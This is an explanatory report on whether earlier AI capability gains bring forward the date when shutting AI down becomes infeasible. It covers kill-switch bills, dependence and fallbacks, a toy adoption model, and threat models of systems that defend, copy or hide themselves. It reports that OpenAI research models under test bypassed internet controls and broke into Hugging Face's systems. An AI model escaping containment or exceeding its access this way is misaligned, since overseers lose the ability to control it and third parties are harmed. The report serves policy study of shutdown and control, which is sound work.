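# Whether the timing of AI capability gains determines when turning AI systems off becomes infeasible

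## What turning AI off means and when it becomes infeasible

Turning off an AI system means stopping the computers that run it or cutting off users' access to them. Companies do this routinely when they retire an old model or block an abusive customer. It is harder in an emergency, when a system has done serious damage or looks likely to, and someone wants it stopped quickly. A technical or legal means of doing that is usually called a kill switch, and in 2026 members of the US Congress proposed laws that would require one.

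A common worry is that if we put off turning AI off, it will become infeasible. As AI systems become more capable, more people and institutions have reason to use them. The more they use them, the more disruptive a shutdown would be, until nobody in charge would accept the disruption. If this is right, the pace of technical progress might determine when shutdown stops being a real option. Whether it does depends partly on how quickly people adopt AI and what alternatives they keep in reserve. It also depends on what "turning AI off" means, because people use the phrase for actions that differ enormously in difficulty.

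### Training, inference and weights

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. During training, software feeds the model examples and adjusts the weights to reduce its mistakes. The first stage of training, which uses the most computation, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts. Inference is the use of the finished model. A company can stop either training or inference without stopping the other. It can cancel its next training run and keep serving customers, or take a model offline while it trains the successor.

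Weights are also easy to copy because they are stored as a file. Many leading developers keep theirs private and let customers send requests over the internet. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model, and the publisher cannot recall the copy. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which deters casual users, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that motivated people can still get copies that others have stored or posted elsewhere.

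### Five things one could turn off

Turning AI off can mean stopping one running agent, one model, one supplier's services, all frontier models (the most capable at a given time), or only the training of new models.

An agent is an AI system that acts with little supervision, for example by browsing the web, editing files and sending instructions to other software. Nicolas Papernot, a computer security specialist at the University of Toronto, explained in NDTV's *Can We Shut Down AI?* (2026) that whoever deployed an agent can stop it by denying it computing power. CIR Magazine's *NCSC: AI agents need emergency shutdown safeguard* (2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to keep this ability to "pull the plug". But stopping an agent does not undo what it has already started. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* (2026) describes an agent that has passed a payment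 instruction to another system, where the payment may go through after the agent has stopped. If an agent has spread a computer worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine), Papernot says defenders would have to interrupt every copy at the same time, device by device.

Thousands of agents and products can run on one model, so withdrawing it affects much more than stopping an agent. The effect may still be smaller than people expect, because a supplier can withdraw a model and keep the product going on a different one, often an older one. GPT-5 is a model, whereas ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other parts. The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that had not become law by the autumn, includes moving dependent operations to a backup system or an earlier version among its graduated measures.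 It would also require a company that receives an emergency order to preserve the model's weights, so the company could later switch the model back on. None of this works for an open-weight model, because its publisher controls only its own copy.

If a supplier shuts down all its services, customers lose the older models too, and need a rival supplier or some way of working without AI. Smaller customers would probably suffer most. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (2026), Darren Guccione, head of Keeper Security, argues that large firms can pay for a range of models, while small ones are likely to depend on the same few. The *AI Kill Switch Act* would require some companies to be able to stop inference, end user access, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. It covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a system that took more than $100 million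 worth of computing to develop.

Nobody can turn off all frontier models. Thierry Poibeau of the French research centre CNRS says in NDTV's article that no single person controls AI as a whole, and Jason Rebholz of the company Evoke Security, in IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated* (2026), compares a universal switch to shutting down the internet globally. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) defines a "Halt" as a global moratorium on developing and deploying frontier AI until researchers have good grounds to think that resuming would not risk catastrophe. An "Off Switch" is the technical, legal and institutional machinery that would let the world begin a Halt on demand, so governments could build one without ever agreeing to a Halt.

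People could keep using existing models if the training of new ones stopped, so the worry that a shutdown will become more disruptive over time applies much less to a training halt. A training halt is also less useful in an emergency. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) treat restricting training, inference and post-training (the refinement of a model after its main training) as separate capacities that governments may need. They point out that once a dangerous model exists, controls on training matter less and governments would have to concentrate on inference. Reliance on AI would also keep growing during a training halt, because people would go on finding uses for the models they already have.

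### Four senses of "infeasible"

A shutdown may be technically impossible, too costly, politically blocked, or pointless unless others shut down their systems too. People tend to conflate these problems, but they have different remedies.

Whether a system can technically be turned off depends more on where it is running than on how important it has become. In Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* (2026), Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation says of a local cutoff, "You literally unplug a cable," but he calls doing it on a global scale almost impossible. Barnett and colleagues similarly regard shutdown as relatively straightforward while a system stays inside data centres, but they are unsure that anyone could shut down a system that had spread across personal computers. For that case, they list measures for further study, including switching off parts of the electrical grid and using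 electromagnetic pulse weapons to disable electronics over a wide area. These measures would themselves do a great deal of damage, so the line between a shutdown that is impossible and one that is too damaging to attempt is not always sharp.

In one sense of "infeasible," the people in charge have the means to shut AI off but would lose more than they expect to save. Papernot warns in NDTV that as businesses and institutions automate more of daily life, cutting off computing power would mean that "all of those other legitimate functions will also grind to a stop." Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns in ITPro of workflows breaking overnight. Neither puts a figure on the loss, and both describe a trend more than a measured level. The worry about capability mostly relies on this sense of "infeasible."

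Politics can block a shutdown that society as a whole could withstand, because the people who would bear the losses may have the power to prevent it, or nobody may have clear authority to order it. On a smaller scale, IT Brew raises the question of whether the vendor or the customer's head of IT shuts off AI that is built into office software. Vermeer says that the incentives do not favour using a kill switch even where building one is trivial. Legislation has been slow even on making shutdown possible, which is a much smaller step than ordering one. ITPro reports that on September 16, 2026, the US Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track an AI Emergency Button Act with that aim, though the vote did not defeat the bill itself.

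Finally, a country or company might be able to shut down its own systems cheaply and with public support, but gain little because its rivals carry on. The UK government rejected calls for a kill switch in September 2026, and Hale's *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (2026) takes its title from a blunt statement of this objection, which refers to super intelligences "created in the US". Open-weight models make the objection stronger. They trail the best private models by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, so a government that shut down its own frontier models would leave models not much weaker in public hands. But the objection does not apply to everything on the list above. For example, a bank benefits from stopping its own misbehaving agent whatever other banks do. Barnett and colleagues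 also suggest that, as a last resort, one state acting alone might impose a moratorium on new advanced chips, because few factories make them.

These barriers also differ in how long they last. Organisations can make a shutdown less disruptive by rebuilding another way to do the work, such as trained staff, older software or a second supplier. Political resistance can collapse after a disaster, and states can sign agreements. Copies of a model that have reached thousands of private machines are much harder to remove. A "last date" for shutdown is therefore more definite for technical impossibility than for the other barriers, because a shutdown they rule out one year could become possible later.

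### What makes a system hard to unplug

In 2023 officials at the UK's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office asked Oliver Sourbut whether people could just unplug AI if it became too dangerous. *Can't we just unplug it?* (2023), his written answer, names six properties that can make any kind of system hard to turn off: rapidity, imperceptibility, robustness, dependence, defence and expansionism. Each comes in degrees, and enough of any one can be sufficient. Sourbut sets aside whether an AI system would have a motive to resist.

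Dependence is the property that most clearly grows with use. Other valuable things come to depend on the system, so removing it damages them too. If engineers find a crack in the only bridge into a town, for example, closing it cuts people off from the hospital. Sourbut adds that the damage always falls on particular people, who then have a reason to oppose the shutdown. His example of dependence is oxygen, which killed off almost all earlier life when it first built up in the atmosphere, but which most living things now need.

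Robustness means having no single point of failure. Backup generators keep a hospital's lights on when the mains supply fails, but they would also make it harder to turn the lights off deliberately. Software engineers build in this kind of redundancy because customers want services that never go down, so robustness too grows mainly with use. A sufficiently capable AI system might also increase robustness, though Sourbut thought the AI of 2023 could not do this.

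Sourbut uses "expansionism" to mean copying, spreading and growing. It makes a system hard to remove because any remaining copy could spread again. Defence covers whatever makes removal dangerous or difficult. For an AI system, it might include hacking, persuasive messaging, control of weapons, and the protection of laws and social norms. Both depend heavily on what a system can do. A weak model cannot break into other computers or talk an official out of a decision, however many customers it has. However, people can help a system spread by copying its weights, or help defend it by campaigning to keep it.

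Rapidity concerns whether people have time to react. A pan of oil can set a kitchen alight before anyone gets the fire blanket out of the drawer. In AI, the main concern is that capable systems might speed up AI research itself, so rapidity falls mainly under capability.

Imperceptibility has two forms. People may not notice that something is powerful, as when a faulty boiler leaks carbon monoxide and nobody switches it off because nobody can smell the gas. Or they may see the power but not the harmful purpose, as with a trusted bookkeeper who is stealing from the firm. This property is the hardest to attribute to either capability gains or other causes. A more capable system may be better at concealment, but researchers already struggle to understand what happens inside present models, and wide use adds interactions among systems that are hard to predict even when each part is well understood.

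Sourbut divides the six slightly differently, by who stands to gain. Developers competing for customers have reason to build in robustness, rapidity and dependence. Imperceptibility, defence and expansionism would benefit the system itself, and he expected those to arrive mostly later, with AI that matches people in all areas and understands its own situation. In the near term, he expected dependence to be the first obstacle to turning AI off. He thought emotional dependence, including concern for the welfare of AI systems, might create as much pressure against unplugging them as economic dependence, so he saw large risks in letting people come to regard them as friends or partners. His best guess was that such concern was misplaced for the AI of the time, though he added that nobody knows.

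That judgement came from general reasoning, before there was much evidence either way, and the order of events now looks less certain. In July 2026, OpenAI research models under test bypassed controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems at another company, Hugging Face. Gulf News points out that the models were running with reduced safeguards, and OpenAI says its products kept working normally. Even so, the kind of abilities needed for defence and expansionism had begun to appear while dependence was still growing.

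### The question, stated exactly

Timing is an open question because the barrier to shutdown could come from what a system can do or from how people use it. If the barrier is a system's own ability to copy or defend itself, it could arrive with that capability, so an earlier capability would mean an earlier barrier. If the barrier is dependence, several steps separate it from the capability. People first have to adopt the system, which raises integration, the share of an organisation's or economy's activity that runs through AI. Some of that activity then has to become dependent, meaning that nobody could do it acceptably without the AI. Those in charge would be unable or unwilling to turn the systems off only once dependence passed a certain level, the shutdown threshold. Each step takes time, and how much time may change if the capability arrives earlier or later.

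Once we have fixed what is to be turned off and what "infeasible" means, we can ask about a capability that arrives some years before the last date for a feasible shutdown. If the capability had arrived a year earlier, would that last date also have come a year earlier?

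## The argument that the incentive to keep AI running grows with capability

The argument that better AI makes shutdown less feasible has five steps:

1. A more capable AI system is worth more to the people who use it.
2. Organisations that do without it fall behind competitors that use it, so nearly all of them adopt it.
3. As AI takes over work, organisations stop keeping up other ways of doing it.
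4. Removing the AI therefore does more damage each year.
5. At some point the damage is more than anyone in charge will accept.

Greater capability directly affects only the first step of the argument, by making AI more useful. Competition then makes its use widespread. Whether ways of working without AI survive depends largely on what employers and governments will pay for, and whether anyone would accept the damage from a shutdown depends on politics and on how dangerous the AI seems. If a capability arrived a year early, the last date for a feasible shutdown would come a full year earlier only if all of these other changes also came a year earlier.

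Most people who make the argument have a broader worry than shutdown, which is that humans will lose control of their economies and governments. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) includes a list of common questions, one of which is why humans couldn't just turn off a dangerous AI. Its answer is that AI could become as central to daily life as the internet, and that growing reliance could make shutdown "not just disruptive, but potentially impossible".

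### Why more capable AI is worth more

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays on how AI might strip ordinary people of economic power, compare AI with the laptop. Companies bought laptops for their analysts, who got more done, but a laptop couldn't do an analyst's job. Drago and Laine then imagine an AI system in 2030 that does any task 20% faster and 10% better than a junior employee, for $10,000 a year, at least 80% less than the employee costs. The figures are only an illustration, but they show why the value of AI might jump as capability grows, since a company saves a salary once a system can do a whole job.

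The claim that the incentive to keep AI running grows with capability is the most secure part of the argument, though capability is only one of the things that make a system important. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a system with fairly limited abilities can have large effects if it is widely used or has a critical role. A mediocre program that schedules every train in a country would be harder to switch off than a brilliant one that a few mathematicians consult. Dependence could therefore keep growing for years after capability stopped improving. Some users, such as a firm that uses AI to sort invoices, also gain little from further improvement.

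### Why it is hard to abstain

In their 2023 overview, Hendrycks and colleagues compare a company that refuses to adopt AI to a clothing maker that still uses manual looms. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper on AI and national security, adds a reason why reliance on AI might lead to more reliance. At first AI writes emails and handles paperwork. Later it runs projects and departments, and then supply chains too complicated for any person to manage. Once some companies operate at that speed, the others need more AI just to keep up. Control can pass to AI without anyone deciding to hand it over, because each step looks sensible at the time.

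*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends the argument from companies to governments and culture. A state that relies on people for its defence and administration may fall behind one that gives AI more power. In culture, the pressure comes from other users. If much conversation and entertainment passes through AI, anyone who doesn't use AI will miss it, and some parts of culture may become as hard to enter without AI as the legal system is without a lawyer. These pressures also strengthen one another, because companies that profit from AI can spend the money on lobbying and shaping public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades.

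Some of AI's competitive advantage comes from law. Kulveit and colleagues note that employers must pay minimum wages, meet safety standards and make social security contributions for human workers, but face few equivalent costs when they use AI. Governments could narrow that gap, for example by taxing AI revenue and using the money to subsidise human work.

*The Intelligence Curse* concedes that an incentive to adopt AI doesn't guarantee adoption, since cultures and institutions are slow to change, but argues that incentives win in the long run. One of its examples is the move from bronze to iron. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite of warriors could have bronze weapons, and that elite dominated. Iron could equip whole armies, and power became less concentrated. The example supports the claim that societies eventually adapt to whatever makes them competitive, but it is little help in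 estimating whether adaptation to AI will take five years or fifty. The last date at which shutdown is feasible depends on that speed. Drago and Laine also list factors that could slow companies' adoption of AI, including regulation, unions, sceptical managers, high costs and weak competition.

Competition explains why one company cannot give up AI alone, but it does not show that companies could not stop together. If every company had to stop on the same day, none would fall behind the others, and each would lose only what AI had contributed to its own work. So where companies use AI mainly to keep up with rivals, a joint shutdown would harm each of them much less than stopping alone. A government could impose such a shutdown on all the companies in its territory.

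This is much harder between countries. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues expect a voluntary moratorium on AI development to fail, because militaries want the capabilities that would trigger it and no state could check that its rivals were complying. Kulveit and colleagues raise a similar problem for any rule that limits AI's influence, because the more of AI's benefits a rule gives up, the stronger the incentive to get around it. They expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps. The 2023 overview is more hopeful about common safety standards, agreements with strong verification, and an international off switch that would bind all sides equally. These disagreements are mostly about whether states can verify and enforce a deal. More capable AI might make a deal more tempting to break, but it doesn't determine whether states can make one.

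### How other ways of working disappear

Drago and Laine describe how a large office-based company might replace its staff with AI. They picture the workforce as a pyramid, with many junior employees at the bottom. The company first hires fewer entry-level staff, because AI can do the simple tasks. As the systems improve, it stops hiring them. Then it lays off junior employees, perhaps during a recession, and later most of the managers. Only the top executives remain, and a few companies might replace even them, though Drago and Laine call this last stage their most speculative.

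The order in which AI replaces jobs also matters for shutdown. Entry-level work teaches people how a company operates, so that they can run it later. A company that stopped hiring juniors last year still has experienced staff who could do the work without AI. In twenty years many of them will have retired, and nobody will have trained to replace them. A company's ability to operate without AI could therefore last many years after it adopts AI, but once lost, could take a long time to rebuild.

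The ability to fall back on human workers could also start to disappear before the AI arrives. If people expect AI to take over a profession, students have less reason to train for it and employers have less reason to pay for training, even though AI cannot yet do the work. Kulveit and colleagues call this "anticipatory disinvestment". The resulting shortage of trained people makes it more necessary to use AI. Even a mistaken forecast of AI capability could have this effect. Early disinvestment therefore makes it hard to infer the last date when shutdown is feasible from the date when AI gains a capability.

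Hendrycks and colleagues describe the most extreme loss of skills. In one of the fictional scenarios in their 2023 overview, AI takes care of almost everything, people have little reason to learn, and society becomes too dependent on AI to reverse the process. They also suggest that AI systems might acquire a lot of know-how that nobody has written down, which would make the systems hard to replace. The scenario illustrates how these effects could combine, but it is not evidence that they will.

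This outcome is avoidable. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that organisations can make interruption less disruptive with independent fallback systems, staff who keep their expertise, and tested procedures for switching over. They list six factors that affect whether people can intervene: whether they can observe what the AI is doing, locate the problem, get authority to act, and isolate the parts involved; how far important functions depend on the AI; and what fallback there is. They don't offer a formula for combining these. A hospital that ran nearly all its scheduling through AI would have high integration, but its dependence would still be low if staff practised doing the job by hand every month.

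The difficulty is that spare staff and regular drills cost money every year, so a competitor that skips them can charge less. The ability to switch AI off may also be unpopular. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that if AI helped run a power grid, people might see an easy way to deactivate it as a threat to a reliable supply. Regulators could remove the competitive disadvantage of keeping a fallback by requiring every company in an industry to have one. Drago and Laine prefer to change the technology, by building AI that helps people do their jobs instead of replacing them. Two AI systems of similar overall ability could then leave very different numbers of people trained to do the work.

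### Whether removal costs more each year

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues compare future AI infrastructure to power grids, "which cannot be shut off without immense costs". They expect people to lose the skills they would need to take over again, making it increasingly prohibitive to shut AI off.

Turning off AI would be like turning off the electrical grid in that many activities would stop at once. The comparison is weaker on substitutes, because most homes have only one grid to draw on, while an AI user can often switch to another supplier or an older model. Substitutes matter because the loss from removing a system depends on the best remaining option, whereas people usually measure the system's benefit against having no AI at all.

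Suppose a law firm's AI improves greatly every year, but the firm can always go back to last year's model. The benefit of AI to the firm keeps growing. Yet if someone withdraws the newest model, the firm loses only a year's improvement and has to switch models. If progress is steady, that loss need not grow. Withdrawing one model could therefore remain feasible even as AI in general became indispensable.

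Conitzer (2026) considers a similar fallback in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, which discusses giving an advanced AI the primary goal of being turned off, as a failsafe in case it turns out to be more powerful than its makers expected. He worries that people might come to depend on such a system, perhaps for their survival, before it found a way to shut itself down. He says they could perhaps go back to slightly less capable AI if the damage from the shutdown is not too immediate. But if a change in the world, such as a widely publicised discovery, made the shutdown possible, the older systems might manage to shut themselves down too.

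When people deliberately shut down a model, an older one is likewise a good substitute only if the reason for the shutdown doesn't also apply to it. If investigators found a flaw shared by several generations of models, customers might have to give up all of them. If governments shut down AI altogether, the only substitutes would be people and conventional software. The argument is strongest in this last case, because AI would have been improving while the people who could replace it became fewer and less practised.

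### Whether anyone would accept the damage

Sienicki and Sienicki describe an organisation that has legal authority over an AI system and physical access to it, but finds intervention increasingly difficult because it has no workable alternative. They think the important question is whether people could reverse the arrangement in practice, rather than whether they have the right to. They also caution that dependence does not by itself mean a loss of control, since people often delegate decisions and stay in control. On their definition, humanity is permanently disempowered only if it has lost any realistic way of regaining its influence.

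Shutting AI systems down could do great damage and still be possible. People accept enormous losses when the alternative looks worse, so the damage from a shutdown has to be compared with the harm the shutdown would prevent.

People disagree widely about how to make that comparison. In the 2023 overview, Hendrycks and colleagues argue that AI's benefits would justify its risks only if the risk of a catastrophe from which humanity could never recover were negligible, for example below 0.001% per century. On that view, stopping a dangerous system would be worth very large losses. That is a claim about what people should do, but their warning about shutdown is a prediction of what people will do, which could be very different. *Superintelligence Strategy* cites the physicist Arthur Compton, who before the first atomic test set the acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.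 Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race might accept a 10% or higher chance of losing control of AI, over 30,000 times Compton's limit, if the alternative were to fall behind a rival. Rivalry between states could therefore block a shutdown even if shutting down would do only modest economic damage.

Danger may also grow along with value, because the same abilities often produce both. A system that is good at finding security flaws can help a company repair its software or help a criminal break in. If danger grows as fast as value, the reasons to shut AI down grow along with the losses from doing so, and AI could become much more useful without ever becoming impossible to give up.

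This works only if people notice the danger in time. Kulveit and colleagues think humans could lose influence during a long period of strong economic growth, which would hide the loss. Hendrycks and colleagues worry in the 2023 overview that a disaster could instead unfold too fast for anyone to respond. AI may also become safer as it becomes more capable, since greater capability can strengthen safeguards, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out. People would then have more reason to keep it running, but also less need to turn it off.

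The people who would suffer from a shutdown are not always the ones who decide on it. *Superintelligence Strategy* mainly proposes that states deter one another from using AI to seek dominance by threatening to sabotage such projects, with anything from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think this sabotage would be relatively easy. They mean it for destabilising projects, not the AI that runs hospitals or shops, but a rival state might not care much how harmful a shutdown was to the country it attacked. The same paper calls AI-enabled weapons increasingly essential to military strength and warns that removing AI from the military would endanger a nation's security. A government that followed this advice might find its own AI harder to give up while becoming better prepared to disable another country's.

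### Whether public anger could change the outcome

Job losses and misuse could turn voters against AI long before it became indispensable. In Drago and Laine's account of the shrinking company, public resentment grows as layoffs spread, but shareholders want the savings and rival companies are making the same cuts. Drago and Laine expect the shareholders to win by default. A disaster might change this. In their 2023 overview, Hendrycks and colleagues quote the saying that aviation regulations are "written in blood", meaning that the rules tend to follow accidents, but they want regulators to act on AI before an accident happens.

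In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine give a deeper reason for doubting that public anger will be enough. They argue that governments and companies look after people mainly because they need their work, taxes or political support. They compare AI to oil. States that live on oil revenue can neglect their citizens, because educating them brings in little extra money. If AI did most of the work, governments and companies could neglect people in the same way, and people would lose the bargaining power that might have let them insist on a shutdown. Drago and Laine suggest watching where government revenue comes from. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average government's revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 30% of government revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. A government that relied on taxes from AI companies as heavily as these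 countries rely on oil would lose much of its revenue if it shut them down, and people living on payments funded by those taxes would lose income too.

But oil states have turned out very differently from one another. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, a little over $8,000 a year, and both had autocrats who had ruled since the 1970s. Oman expanded its public services, and child mortality fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109 per thousand in 2010. Norway is one of the richest countries in the world, with a public fund worth over $300,000 per person.

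Drago and Laine respond to these cases. They accept the explanation, from researchers Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, that credible threats of revolt push some autocrats to build welfare states. But they think an autocrat with advanced AI could spot threats early and put down revolts with drones, so the threat of revolt would no longer have this effect. They say Norway was already a stable democracy with a capable bureaucracy when it found oil, and that few countries can match that.

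The reply about Norway also suggests that earlier capability gains could make it either harder or easier to keep the power to turn AI off. Norway did well because its institutions came before its oil money. Voters who want that power have the most leverage while employers still need their work and governments still need their taxes. If capability arrives sooner, they have less time to use that leverage. But if early layoffs or an early disaster make them angry enough, they might use it sooner, and restrict AI or require fallbacks before dependence builds up.

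## A simple model of when the cost of shutdown crosses a limit

A simple model helps show how much the last feasible date for a shutdown depends on AI capability and how much on other factors. The model is this report's own illustration and all its numbers are invented, so it can show which quantities matter but can't predict the year.

Let a be the share of an economy's output that runs through AI, and s the fraction of that output with no fallback. If someone turned off all AI for a year, the economy would lose about a × s of that year's output. With 30% of output running through AI and no fallback for half of it, the loss would be 15%. Suppose the people in charge would accept a loss of at most 10%, which is then the shutdown threshold.

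New technologies often spread along an S-curve: slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the last users hold out. The model uses a standard formula for such a curve, the logistic:

a = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.8 × (t − m)))

Here t is the date in years and m is the midpoint, when half of output runs through AI. With a growth rate of 0.8, the ratio of output that runs through AI to output that doesn't multiplies by about 2.2 each year. At that rate, the share a takes five and a half years to rise from 10% to 90%.

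The loss reaches the limit when a equals 10% divided by s. If s is 0.5, that happens when a is 20%, about 1.7 years before the midpoint. If trained staff and older software could cover three quarters of the work, s would be 0.25, and the loss would not reach the limit until a was 40%, 1.2 years later. If s is 0.10 or less, the loss never reaches the limit, even when almost everything runs through AI.

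| Part with no fallback (s) | AI share at which the loss reaches 10% | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 10% | 2.7 years before the midpoint |
| 0.50 | 20% | 1.7 years before |
| 0.25 | 40% | 0.5 years before |
| 0.15 | 67% | 0.9 years after |
| 0.12 | 83% | 2.0 years after |
| 0.10 or less | none | never |

A small improvement in fallback delays the date more as s approaches 0.10. Cutting s from 1 to 0.5 delays it by one year, and cutting s from 0.15 to 0.12 delays it by slightly more than a year. Raising the limit has the same effect as cutting s, because the two affect the date only through their ratio. If s is 0.5, a government willing to lose 20% of output instead of 10% would gain 1.2 years, the same as it would by halving s to 0.25.

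### What a one-year shift in capability does

Capability is not in the formula, so it affects the last date for shutdown only by changing the adoption curve, the fallback or the limit. If a capability and its adoption both came a year earlier, with the same fallback and limit, the whole curve and that date would also move a year earlier.

Suppose instead that hospitals, banks and government offices spent most of the extra year testing the system, signing contracts and retraining staff. The midpoint might then come only four months earlier, and so would the last date.

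A capability that arrives early could even make the last date later. Suppose the midpoint came a year early but surprised employers, who had not yet stopped training people for the work, so that s was 0.25 instead of 0.5. The loss would then reach the limit almost three months later than if the capability had arrived on time. This is an extreme case, since s would have to halve, but the mechanism is just the reverse of the anticipatory disinvestment that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

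### The chance of disaster that would justify a shutdown

The loss people would accept from a shutdown depends on the danger, so nobody would hold to a 10% limit in every case. A more useful measure is the break-even probability, which is the chance of disaster at which the expected harm avoided by a shutdown equals the loss it causes. If the disaster would do damage worth ten years' output and a one-year shutdown would certainly prevent it, the break-even probability is a × s divided by ten.

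The break-even probability for a loss of 10% of output is 1%, so the fixed limit applies to people who think the chance of disaster is 1%. If new evidence convinced them that the chance was 5%, they ought to accept a loss of up to 50% of a year's output, and the loss never gets that high when s is 0.5. One alarming test result, if people believed it, could therefore do more to keep shutdown feasible than years of work on fallbacks.

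Even if the whole economy ran through AI with no fallback, a one-year shutdown would break even at a 10% chance of disaster. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race might accept a higher risk than that. If they did, the economic cost of a one-year pause could not explain their choice, at least for a disaster this large. The explanation would have to be the rivalry itself, or doubt about whether the pause would work.

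If a shutdown would only halve the chance of disaster, the break-even probability doubles. If the danger would return as soon as the systems came back on, the year of shutdown would help only through what people managed to fix during it. The break-even probability also depends on the size of the disaster. If the disaster cost a single year's output, every break-even probability here would be ten times higher, while for human extinction it would be far lower.

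### Gradual and sudden gains

How much of the economy runs through AI when people notice a danger depends partly on how suddenly capability grows. If it grows gradually, useful systems may be around for years before any of them is dangerous. If a is 30% when the danger appears and s is 0.5, a one-year shutdown would cost 15% of output and break even at 1.5%. On the model's curve, the loss would have passed the 10% limit eight months earlier.

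If a dangerous capability appears suddenly, a might be only 5%. With the same s, a shutdown would cost 2.5% of output and break even at a 0.25% chance of disaster. That is a sixth of the cost in the earlier case, but there would be much less time to act. The economy would take almost two more years to become dependent enough for the loss to reach the limit, and the disaster might happen long before then. Officials would also have had little experience of such systems. Even with experience, it is hard to tell a 0.25% chance of disaster, which would justify a shutdown, from a 0.025% chance, which would not.

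AI researchers have argued for years about which of these is more likely, a debate known as "takeoff speeds". In 2018, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He expected a slow takeoff, with weaker AI already transforming the world before anyone built very powerful AI. If he is right, a shutdown will be expensive by the time it is most needed.

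The LessWrong forum post *a slow takeoff might still look fast* questions whether the economy would give that much warning. Even if AI improved steadily, it might have little effect on total output until it was about to produce most of it. Christiano's reply includes a simple calculation that assumes AI does the same work as people and its output triples every year. World output first doubles within a year when AI goes from matching human output to producing three times as much. Over the previous four years, AI had already doubled the total by going from almost nothing to matching human output, so the takeoff only just counts as slow.

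This calculation produces the same kind of S-curve as the model above, with a growth rate of 1.1 instead of 0.8. AI's share of output would go from 10% to 50% in two years. With s at 0.5, the loss would reach the limit a little over a year and a half after AI reached 4% of output. So a takeoff that is slow by Christiano's definition could still leave little time for a government that waited until AI was visible in the national accounts.

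In the same reply, Christiano raised his estimate of the chance of a fast takeoff from 30% to 40–50%, though nearly all of his fast cases were close to the boundary. He thought the most important unknown was how much revenue advanced AI would earn before it became transformative. Tens of trillions of dollars would make a slow takeoff very likely, while tens or hundreds of billions would leave the speed uncertain.

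A report by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, measures takeoff speed by capability instead of output, as the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. The cost of a shutdown depends on what people actually use AI for, which could lag far behind what it is capable of. *My AI Opinions*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a 25% chance that it will take less than three years to get from AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to AI that actually does half of them, and a 50% chance that it will take less than ten.

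These are one writer's guesses, but the width of the range matters. If adoption takes ten years or more, a could still be low when a danger appears, even if capability had grown gradually. People would then have both the low shutdown cost of the sudden case and the long warning of the gradual case.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes about AI forecasting, argues in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* that the date to watch for is the point of no return, when people trying to reduce the risks from AI can no longer reduce them much. This could come years before any AI system has political power. In one of his examples, which is close to the gradual case, fairly weak AI systems spread through the economy and make so much money that political opposition prevents anyone from slowing things down.

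Kokotajlo's other examples have little to do with economic dependence. In one, a superhuman system is still confined, but nobody knows how to make it safe and other developers will soon release their own. Almost no output runs through the system, so shutting it down would cause almost no loss in the model, but it would also achieve very little. In the other, AI is good at persuasion and not much else, and it has made public debate so tribal that governments can't take the risk seriously. Kokotajlo adds that influence might decline over several years rather than disappear in a day. The model's loss also rises smoothly, and the model gives a precise "last date" only because the limit is set at exactly 10%.

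### When the harm becomes clear too late

Comparing costs with risks requires knowing something about the risks. In 1980 David Collingridge, a British historian of science, argued that this knowledge tends to come too late. While a technology is new, people could change it easily but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes the other half of his dilemma: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

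The outcome in the model depends on whether people recognise the harm before the loss reaches the limit. If they recognise it when a is 15%, they have about five months to act if s is 0.5, and about twenty if s is 0.25. Better fallback gives people more time to recognise the harm, though it doesn't reveal the harm any sooner.

Collingridge also looked for ways around the dilemma, which Genus and Stirling think later writers have neglected. He called the cost of correcting a mistaken decision the "control cost", which is close to what a × s measures. When nobody knows the control cost in advance, he preferred technologies with low fixed costs, and he wanted societies to keep several options open rather than rely on one. He thought technologies were hardest to control when they had long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and specialised infrastructure.

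AI data centres have all four features, but a small firm that subscribes monthly to an AI assistant has almost none of them. It could cancel tomorrow if its staff still knew how to do the work. So the supplier may at first have much more to lose from a shutdown than most of its customers.

Collingridge also noticed that forecasts can create the dependence they predict. Energy planners in his day expected demand to grow and built power stations just in case. Consumers responded to the extra supply by using more electricity, which made the forecasts look right. The same could happen with AI if companies built data centres for demand that did not yet exist and then cut prices to fill them. The share of output running through AI would rise partly because investors had expected it to, whatever happened to capability.

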